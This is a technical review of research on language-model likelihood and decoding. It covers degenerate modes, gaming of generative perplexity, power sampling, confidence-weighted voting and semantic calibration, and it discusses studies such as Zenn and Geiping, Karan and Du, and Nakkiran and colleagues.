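The coin example explains why the mode is unusual, but not why it can be wrong, as an empty translation is. Stahlberg and Byrne thought the models were at fault because they didn't account for whether a translation conveys the source's meaning. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly can have a degenerate mode, which they call the bad mode problem.

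Suppose there are N good outputs, all equally likely, and k bad ones that share a total probability of ε. Each good output has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one has ε/k. A bad output is therefore the mode whenever

$$\varepsilon > \frac{k}{N+k}$$

When a simple sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad outputs, each bad output is more probable than each good translation only if bad outputs make up more than a third of the data. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, which, with the same 10 bad outputs, lowers the threshold to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would give each bad output about 10¹⁷ times the probability of each good abstract, but sampling from that model would almost never produce a bad one.

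The opposite kind of noise makes the most likely text better than a typical sample. Suppose every word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10% chance of a spelling error. A sampled story contains ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. The most probable story still has no errors, because each word has many possible misspellings but only one correct spelling. Ratings rise with likelihood before they fall, perhaps because raising likelihood first removes scattered mistakes, which take many forms, and then leads to a few stock failures.

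Yoshida and colleagues computed exact modes for several models, including Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions:

| Model | Prompts with an empty mode |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA 7B (base) | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA) | 16.0% |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA) | 7.7% |

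The translation results fit this account closely. The most likely translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty output fell as sentences got longer. The number of acceptable translations grew so quickly that the probability of each one fell even faster.

If the problem is a few bad outputs sitting on top of many good ones, excluding the bad ones should uncover something decent. Yoshida and colleagues first did this by fixing the length. These are the likeliest translations of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand:

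| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Likeliest translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty output was the most likely, with a probability of only 1 in 2,700, and the full sentence was about five times less likely. In the examples examined, the most likely outputs were nearly always fluent and relevant once the required length allowed a complete sentence. However, exact search was feasible only up to 12 tokens.

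LLaMA's modes had other faults, such as repeating the prompt, that a fixed length can't exclude. For these, Yoshida and colleagues conditioned on quality. By Bayes' rule, where a means "this response is good":

$$\log p(y \mid x, a) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, y) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every response. They estimated the middle one with a classifier trained on a reward model's scores, and added it to the likelihood during beam search. People preferred the result to ordinary beam search 55.0% of the time, and preferred ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. They acknowledge that some of that gain may come from selecting what the reward model favors rather than from removing broken outputs. The result bears on endorsement because the improvement required adding a kind of verdict to the likelihood, in the form of an estimate of whether a given response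 is good.

### Perplexity as a quality score

Researchers also use likelihood to grade text from other models. Developers of diffusion language models, which refine a whole noisy draft at once, usually can't compute the probability their model assigns to a text. Instead, they score its samples with GPT-2 Large and report the result as generative perplexity, where lower is better.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what this rewards. For a generator G, a scorer R and samples of L tokens:

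$$\log \text{PPL} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)\right]$$

The second term measures how far the generator's distribution is from the scorer's, and a good generator should make it small. The first term is the generator's entropy, which falls when its output is less varied. A generator that always outputs the scorer's most likely text therefore gets the best possible score, better than a perfect copy of the scorer would get.

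A program written to show that likely text can be poor lists the 400 most common tokens in order, then starts again. On web text its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 20.7 for Plaid, one of the best diffusion models, and 17.1 for real text. A sample of 1,024 tokens runs through the list about two and a half times, so GPT-2 can probably predict everything after the first pass by copying. If it predicted the repeats perfectly, the first pass could have a perplexity of 2,000 and the overall figure would still be 19.6. The list also scored better than real text on the usual safeguard, which checks that a sample contains a variety of tokens.

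This is also a problem for recognizing good text by its information content, since a list of common tokens can have a value close to that of human text. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) likewise reports surprisingly low perplexity in looping text and concludes that perplexity alone can't detect degeneration.

Generative perplexity still tracks human preference to some extent. Nine people compared excerpts from twelve trained generators and real text, and their published ratings imply a rank correlation of about 0.66 between low perplexity and human preference among the generators. The main exception is CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the twelve but ranked ninth in human preference. This resembles the likelihood trap, in that the trend fails where likelihood is highest. The ranking is approximate because it is based on only 300 comparisons.

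Franca and Tong also had four language models judge pairs of samples. Three of the judges ranked the token list, and three similar tricks, below every trained generator, so their direct judgments identified poor text that likelihood had not. The judges were much newer than GPT-2, so the experiment doesn't show a single model's likelihood disagreeing with its own judgment.

### Tasks with one right answer

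Most of this evidence comes from stories, web text and translation, where many outputs are acceptable. The bad mode account predicts fewer problems with the most likely text when few outputs are acceptable. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* by comparing translation with grammatical error correction, using the same kind of network for both. They measured how open-ended each task is by how much human answers to the same item differ.

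In translation, quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, it levelled off at a width of about 10, and wider beams always found the most likely output. That output held 40% of the probability on average, so a bad output was unlikely to be more probable. Within each task, too, probability was spread more thinly for sentences that people translated or corrected in more varied ways.

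General-purpose models show this problem too. When Yoshida and colleagues found a non-empty mode in base LLaMA, the prompt was usually a factual request with a single answer. For short answers like these, an empty or looping mode matters less than the competition between wordings described earlier.

Mathematics is harder to classify because a problem can have one correct answer but countless ways to write the working. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems of this kind from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. All the models looped when they nearly always took the most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, a small model called OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. Harder problems generally caused more looping.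 The relevant factor is the number of ways to write the text being scored, so the likelihood of the final answer should be treated separately from the likelihood of the working. This leaves open whether more likely working is also more often correct, since working can be wrong even when it is fluent and free of loops.

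## Whether likelier answers are more often correct

Several popular methods for getting better answers from a language model rely on the assumption that likelier responses are more often correct. Low-temperature sampling favours likely tokens at each step, and best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the likeliest. Zenn and Geiping tested this assumption and found that whether it held depended on which responses they compared.

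### Four kinds of comparison

They used open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, none larger than 8 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions. (The paper gives the number of models as 14 in one place and 12 in another; the ones it lists add up to 14.) The models answered up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks:

- MATH500: competition mathematics
- GPQA: hard multiple-choice science questions
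- MMLU: exam questions, here on algebra, anatomy and astronomy
- MedQA: medical exam questions
- HumanEval: short programs
- IFEval: prompts that test whether a response follows instructions, such as a required format

Each model answered with eight decoding methods, which are procedures for picking text using the model's probabilities. Four of them adjust the probabilities one token at a time. The other four, which include beam search and best-of-N, aim for responses that are likely as a whole. This allowed four comparisons:

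| What varies | What stays fixed | Were likelier responses more often right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding method | Model, benchmark | Not reliably |
| A setting of the method | Model, benchmark, method | About as often less right as more right |
| Question | Model, benchmark, method, setting | Usually |
| Response | All of these and the question | Not on average, except on MATH500 |

The first two rows concern the choice of method. Changing a setting, such as the number of samples in best-of-N, almost always made responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling, even when Zenn and Geiping picked each method's best setting after seeing the results.

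In the between-question comparison, likelihood correlated positively with correctness on most benchmarks. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for one base model after binning. Plain rank correlations were less extreme but followed the same pattern. Dividing by length barely changed them, so length alone is unlikely to explain the link.

The exception was IFEval, where base models' likelier responses were less often correct. For some of these models, the negative correlation was large. Base models may have seen too few instructions in training, or they may give high probability to natural continuations that ignore the required format. Post-trained models had small positive correlations on IFEval.

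Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt and correlated log-probability with correctness within each set. The correlations fell about evenly on both sides of zero for both base and post-trained models, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The responses were similar to one another because they were sampled at low temperature, and a narrow range of likelihoods can make a link between likelihood and correctness hard to detect. But the correlations also centred near zero when the responses to a prompt came from different decoding methods, though that check is noisy because it has only one response per method.

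Likelihood was a better guide to correctness where the model was more accurate. Across benchmarks, methods and models, accuracy correlated with the strength of the between-question link at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Individual prompts showed a similar trend, though with a lot of scatter. A plausible reason is that likelihood measures how typical a response is for the model. The typical response is correct on questions the model usually gets right, but on questions it usually gets wrong, its usual mistake has a higher likelihood than the correct answer.

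### How difficulty alone produces a correlation

As in the first section's example, pooling easy and hard questions can make likelihood look more informative than it is. Here are 15 invented responses to three questions, in which difficulty accounts for the whole correlation:

| Question | Log-probabilities of right responses | Log-probabilities of wrong responses | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
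| Easy | −18, −19, −21, −22 | −20 | 80% |
| Medium | −39, −41 | −38, −40, −42 | 40% |
| Hard | −60 | −58, −59, −61, −62 | 20% |

Among responses to the same question, a right one is likelier than a wrong one in half of the pairs, an AUROC of 0.5, so likelihood does no better than chance at telling them apart. When responses to all the questions are pooled, a right one is likelier than a wrong one in 43 of 56 pairs, an AUROC of 0.77. Sorting the pooled responses into three bins of five by log-probability, as Zenn and Geiping do with ten bins, gives a correlation of 0.98 between the bins' average log-probability and their accuracy.

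A standard identity separates the two sources. Write ℓ for a response's log-probability, c for its correctness (1 or 0) and Q for the question. Then:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, c) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Q],\ \mathbb{E}[c \mid Q]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, c \mid Q)\big]$$

The first term is the covariance of the questions' averages, and the second is the average of the covariances within each question. In the example, the first term accounts for the entire total of 4.0.

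*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates comparisons within a question from comparisons between questions by reporting two numbers instead of a pooled AUROC. The first is the within-question AUROC, averaged over questions that have both right and wrong responses. The second measures how well the score orders questions by how often the model gets them right.

Because likelihood depends on a question's difficulty, the likelihood of a single response is of very limited use in judging that response. Suppose a model answers the medium question and its response has a log-probability of −40. Compared with responses to other questions, that score is middling, and it correctly suggests a middling chance of being right. But a contradictory answer with a log-probability of −39 would get almost the same estimate. The score reflects how well the model does on questions like this one, but it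 isn't a verdict on the response, because a verdict would have to distinguish the response from one that contradicts it.

The question-level information can still be useful for deciding when to answer. If a system answered only when the log-probability was above −30 and passed everything else to a person, 80% of its answers would be correct in this example, instead of 47%. But choosing the likeliest of the five responses to each question would get one of the three questions right, while choosing at random would get an average of 1.4 right.

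### Voting with and without likelihood

Self-consistency is a common method that samples several responses and returns the most frequent final answer. If likelihood separated right from wrong responses to the same question, giving likelier responses more weight should improve the vote. Zenn and Geiping found that plain majority voting generally did better when the responses came from low-temperature sampling.

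The arithmetic suggests why. If responses come straight from the model, each response y already turns up with probability p(y | x), so the expected votes for an answer a are proportional to the total probability of all the responses that end in a. Weighting each vote by its probability counts that probability twice:

$$\text{plain vote for } a \propto \sum_{y \to a} p(y \mid x), \qquad \text{weighted vote for } a \propto \sum_{y \to a} p(y \mid x)^2$$

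Suppose ten different workings lead to "42", each with a probability of 0.05, and a single working leads to "17" with a probability of 0.30. The plain vote favours 42 by 0.50 to 0.30, but weighting each vote by the probability of its working favours 17 by 0.090 to 0.025. As in surface form competition, the probability of one answer is split, here among workings rather than synonyms.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It measures how often a correct response has higher confidence than an incorrect response to the same question. That share rose almost steadily as the confidence gap widened. However, the measure can be used with any confidence score, including a model's judgment of its own answer. The result is therefore good evidence that some score can distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question, but weak evidence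 that sequence likelihood can.

### Power sampling

The best case for likelihood comes from mathematics and programming. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved the answers of small models without any training or grading, using only the models' own likelihoods. Their method, power sampling, draws from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

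With α = 4, the value they mostly use, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so separately at each token, which can give different results. Suppose a response can begin with A (probability 0.4) or B (0.6). A has one possible continuation and B has two equally likely ones, so the three full responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With the same exponent of 4, the chance of choosing A under low-temperature sampling is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or 16%. Under power sampling it is 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴), or 61%, because A leads to the most likely full response. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step can leave the model with no good way to continue.

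The sum in the formula runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the new text y′ with the old text y, and keep the new one with probability A (below).
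4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the response is complete.

$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability that step 2 turns y into y′. Including it corrects for some rewrites coming up more often than others. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

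These are Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row is a version of the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on mathematics problems:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

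Power sampling scored nearly as high as reinforcement learning on mathematics and higher on programming. The average response length on MATH500 rose from 600 to 679 tokens, so the gain didn't come from favouring short responses. But low-temperature sampling alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. Sharpening whole responses instead of single tokens added the other 6.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states the underlying assumption outright: among continuations of a fixed prompt, the ones that a base model finds likelier tend to be more often correct. That is a within-question claim, and an identity in Zenn and Geiping's paper shows how much depends on it. Applied to correctness c(y), it says:

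$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(c(y),\ \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

The left side is how fast accuracy on a prompt changes as sharpening increases, and the right side is the covariance between correctness and log-probability among responses to that prompt. More sharpening improves accuracy exactly when this covariance is positive and reduces it when the covariance is negative. The formula does not include the correlation between correctness and log-probability across questions.

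Zenn and Geiping's tests of two power samplers fit this. Both reliably found more probable responses, but these were not always correct more often than responses from low-temperature sampling. One had its clearest advantage on MATH500, the benchmark with positive within-question correlations. Majority voting over power samples also mostly improved on MATH500 and got worse on GPQA and MMLU.

Power sampling can also fail within mathematics when the problems are too hard for the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with a 4-billion-parameter base model that solved only about a tenth of the problems. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8% and greedy decoding scored 13.3%. On the 2022–2024 problems, power sampling scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding's 11.1%. The share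 of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Both increases would be expected if power sampling moves responses toward the degenerate modes described earlier.

Karan and Du acknowledge that maximizing likelihood outright is probably not the best approach to reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4, though it changed little for α above 2.

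### Log-likelihood as a reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a theory of why using a model's own likelihoods might help. Training a model on its own outputs can't add information, so any improvement has to come from knowledge that was already there but hard to get at. Finding the likeliest response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no fast general method is known, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. A model could therefore "recognize" a response that it would almost never produce. Huang and colleagues use sharpening for any process that shifts a model toward responses that score highly on some reward computed from the model itself. The simplest such reward is the log-likelihood:

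$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x)$$

One way to sharpen a model is to draw many responses per prompt, keep the likeliest and fine-tune the model on those. Another is reinforcement learning on the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the second method is again the power distribution, proportional to p(y | x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives Karan and Du's exponent of 4.

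How hard this is depends on how rarely the likeliest response y* comes up. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient, averaged over prompts:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^* \mid x)}\right]$$

If the likeliest response to every prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the coefficient is 1,000, and it takes about 1,000 samples per prompt to see that response once. In the worst case, any method that learns only from samples and their likelihoods provably needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient.

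These theorems concern reaching the likeliest response, not whether that response is good. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their framing assumes the likeliest response is useful, and they support this assumption with experiments. In tests with seven models and six tasks, picking the likeliest of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding. They also plot log-probabilities for one model on mathematics problems, where correct responses are noticeably likelier than incorrect ones. However, the plot pools responses to different problems, so differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern.

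Zenn and Geiping tried the fine-tuning version by training Qwen3 base models on the models' own high-likelihood responses to half of each benchmark and testing them on the other half. Training on power samples often helped on MATH500. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed, and training on ordinary low-temperature samples often worked better. Since likelihood is a poor guide to correctness when accuracy is low, they warn that a model may need to be fairly good at a task before it can improve this way. Otherwise, the training would reinforce its mistakes.

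### When the model reasons first

Zenn and Geiping kept Qwen3's reasoning mode out of their main tests because its long reasoning kept hitting their 3,072-token limit. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens and collected eight responses to each of 1,171 problems from eight models. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, account for four of the eight because each was run with reasoning on and off. Differences in training therefore can't explain any difference between a model's two modes.

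The study asks how often a model's wrong answers agree with each other. If n responses to a problem are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This index is the chance that two wrong responses, picked at random, give the same answer. If five responses are wrong and their answers are 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, the index is 6/20, or 0.3.

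Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). On MATH-500, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of different answers it gave across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. Several of the ten differences are too noisy to count individually, so the evidence is that all ten are in the same direction. The pattern also held among problems that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning.

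Agreement among a reasoning model's responses is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, because the model can repeat the same mistake. This doesn't hurt voting much overall, since reasoning also makes mistakes rarer. On average, fewer than half the responses were right on 14% of problems with reasoning on and 37% with it off.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence across eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations in total. None beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five results were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighting changed the winning answer in about 1,000 of 65,576 cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56% of those. This extends Zenn and Geiping's result on voting to reasoning models and to scores other than likelihood.

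Althoubi also reports that a higher log-probability for the final answer can count for or against a response. In a fitted combination of six signals, its weight for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with reasoning on. One explanation is that the reasoning settles on an answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain whether the reasoning is right or wrong. The larger model's weight was negative in both modes, so the sign changed for only one of the two models. Each weight describes what log-probability adds to the other five signals, including agreement, so a negative weight doesn't mean that likelier answers are less often correct when log-probability is considered alone.

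### Response length as a predictor

Althoubi also tested length as a confidence score. On MATH-500, ranking responses from shortest to longest gave an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model. Harder problems need longer working, so length, too, mostly reflects the difficulty of the question.

How well length predicts correctness depends heavily on the format of the task. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. On MATH-500, its AUROC was about the same for models with and without reasoning training, and was highest for Gemma 3 27B, which has none. Other signals can also partly reflect length. For one model, counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

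The next table compares AUROCs on MATH-500, which Althoubi used for fitting, with those on the other four benchmarks together:

| Signal | Change in AUROC away from MATH-500 | Models that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | −0.22 to −0.08 | 8 of 8 |
| Agreement among responses | −0.17 to +0.01 | 7 of 8 |
| Probe on internal activations | −0.21 to +0.15 | 6 of 8 |
| Log-probability | −0.01 to +0.15 | 1 of 8 |

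Log-probability transferred best, but these figures are changes in performance, and agreement was still the strongest single signal. The fitted combination of all six signals beat agreement by 0.012 when the average included MATH-500, but did no better than agreement on benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

Part of the weakness on multiple-choice questions is unavoidable. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, no score computed from its output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the chance of guessing right and K the share of questions it knows. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the best possible AUROC is:

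$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA's four-option questions correctly. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, lucky guesses made up 53% of its correct responses, and no score could have an AUROC above about 0.73. The same limit may partly explain why Zenn and Geiping found weaker correlations on GPQA, MMLU and MedQA than on MATH500. It can't explain the weak results on HumanEval, where a model has to write a working program.

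Likelihood sometimes predicts correctness better than length does. In *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a model build its answers one character at a time and multiplied the probabilities of the characters it chose. For multiplication problems, this product ranked right answers above wrong ones better than length did, but it was a poor estimate of the chance that an answer was right. On a second task, finding a word from its definition, only 13 of 2,347 answers were right, too few to compare the two measures.

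### A floor, not a target

Likelihood may still help to rule out the worst responses, even if the likeliest is no more trustworthy than the next few. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested accepting only responses above a log-probability threshold. As they raised the threshold to about −2.5, it quickly became more accurate at separating correct responses from incorrect ones. Accuracy then levelled off, and it fell above −1 because the threshold was rejecting many correct responses. They conclude that likelihood works better as a minimum standard than as something to maximize.

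The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could occur even if likelihood tracked correctness perfectly. If every response above −3 were right and every response below it wrong, a threshold of −1 would still sort badly, since it would reject all the right responses between −3 and −1. The plateau is stronger evidence, because it means that raising the threshold through that range brought little benefit. The numbers are unlikely to carry over to other models or tasks, where typical log-probabilities differ.

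Their second experiment gives more direct evidence because it compares responses to the same problem. They drew 100 responses per problem and kept 25. The 25 most likely included a correct response for 92% of problems. A varied set of 25, chosen after grouping the responses by meaning, included one for up to 95%, because correct responses were spread over several groups and the most likely responses tended to repeat each other.

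Their decoding method applies this by maximizing variety among responses that clear a quality floor:

$$\max_y\ S_{\text{div}}(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{\text{quality}}(y) \ge \varepsilon$$

S_div measures how much a response differs in meaning from the others. S_quality is computed from token probabilities. It gives less weight to later tokens, which are easier to predict, and uses a cap so that a few near-certain tokens can't dominate. The floor ε is a fraction of the score that greedy decoding achieves on the same prompt, so unlike a fixed cut-off, it adjusts to the difficulty of the question.

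## When a model's probabilities match its accuracy

As the examples in the first section showed, a score can rank answers perfectly but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Researchers therefore measure ranking and calibration separately.

### A good ranking and a good probability

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Two (invented) scores for its answers could look like this:

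| | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Score B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column uses the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_m in the bin:

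$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

The likelihoods of long responses are at best like Score A, because however they rank the responses, they are far too small to be the chances of being correct. This is easy to fix with some graded answers, by checking how often answers with a given score were right. Score B can't be fixed because it is the same for all ten answers.

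Calibration is also measured over a set of questions, so it doesn't show that the probability assigned to any single response is reliable. If a model assigns 70% to every answer and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, it is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two but badly calibrated on each subject alone. Knowing that 70% matches the model's accuracy on the mix is little help to someone asking it a chemistry question.

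### Calibrated letters

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found all three poorly calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the answer options with letters in the prompt and compared the letters' probabilities. The largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The format mattered a lot. Without visible options, different wordings of the same answer would split its probability. Replacing an option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

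Post-training seemed to undo this calibration. The same study found that models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences looked miscalibrated, though adjusting the temperature (dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities) mostly corrected this on several tests. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration after it. A poorly calibrated model's likelihoods can still be useful for ranking its answers. In Zenn and Geiping's tests, likelihood still had some power to rank post-trained models' answers to different questions.

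These results are about next-token calibration, where a single token holds the whole answer. Most answers have no such token.

### Calibrated meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea to open-ended answers by counting meanings instead of strings:

1. Sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1, which means straight from the model's own distribution.
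2. Put responses that give the same answer into one class.
3. Take the largest class as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the model's confidence.
4. Over many questions, check whether answers held with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

They call a model that passes semantically calibrated. If B(x, y) is the class of response y to question x, the sampled share estimates the total probability of every string in the class:

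$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

This total can be large when every term in it is tiny. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, once in a word or two and once in a full sentence (the numbers are invented):

| Style | Wordings that mean "Paris" | Average probability of each | Log-probability at that average | Share of the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 2 | 0.35 | −1.0 | 70% |
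| Sentence | 7,000 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 70% |

The model is equally confident in Paris both times, but a typical sentence is 3,500 times less likely than a typical brief answer. Dividing the log-likelihood by length doesn't recover the 70%. The geometric mean of the token probabilities would be 0.40 if the sentence had ten tokens and 0.63 if it had twenty, and neither figure depends on how many other sentences say the same thing. A response's likelihood is still a lower bound on the total probability of all responses with the same meaning, because that total includes it.

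For mathematics, a program sorts responses into classes by extracting and comparing their final answers. For most other responses, Nakkiran and colleagues had another language model extract the answers and group the ones that match, so the measured confidence depends partly on that model.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the match between a base model's probabilities and its accuracy is a by-product of minimizing prediction loss. Base models aren't trained for it directly.

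Take all the questions on which a model has 70% confidence in its top answer, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. One could multiply the probability of every response in the top class by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is 1. With confidence c and accuracy a, the average loss on these questions changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(s) = \log(1 - c + cs) - a\log s$$

The slope at s = 1 is c − a, or 0.1 here, so lowering s a little reduces the loss. The best value, s = 0.64, reduces confidence to 60% and the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If confidence already equalled accuracy, the slope would be zero and no such change would help. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence is calibrated for a given way of grouping answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Kalai and colleagues use a simpler version of the argument, in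 which they rescale the probabilities of all outputs above a single probability threshold.

The rest of the argument is less certain. It assumes that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but has only partial theoretical support. One then has to ask when this improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the adjustment over its next-token probabilities:

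$$\tilde{p}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big[1 + (s-1)\,g_t\big]$$

Here g_t is the chance that the response will end up in the top class, given the tokens up to and including y_t. With s = 0.64, the weight of "Paris" as a first token falls to 0.64 of its old value, because it settles the answer as Paris. "Lyon" keeps its full weight. The weight of "The", which leaves a 70% chance of a Paris answer, falls to 0.75 of its old value.

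To make this adjustment, the model needs a good estimate, before it writes anything, of which answer it will give and how likely it is to give it. It doesn't need to know the right answer. This estimate is easy to make when the question asks for a capital city and hard when the problem takes a page of working. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) supports the second point, reporting that as reasoning models work through hard problems, the distribution over their possible final answers stays spread out for a while and then collapses abruptly.

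The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but not in models that write out their reasoning (chain of thought) or in models trained with reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization, whose objectives are not prediction losses.

### The tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics sets (GSM8K, with grade-school problems, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written-out reasoning.

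| | Word or phrase | Sentence | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | Nearly all calibrated | Nearly all calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were about as well calibrated when answering in sentences as in single words, even though the same answer can be worded in far more ways as a sentence. Model size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters.

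Base models that reason are underconfident because their most common answer is usually right but leads the other answers by only a modest margin. If that answer makes up 60% of the samples on each of 100 problems and is right on 98 of them, the model's confidence is 38 points too low.

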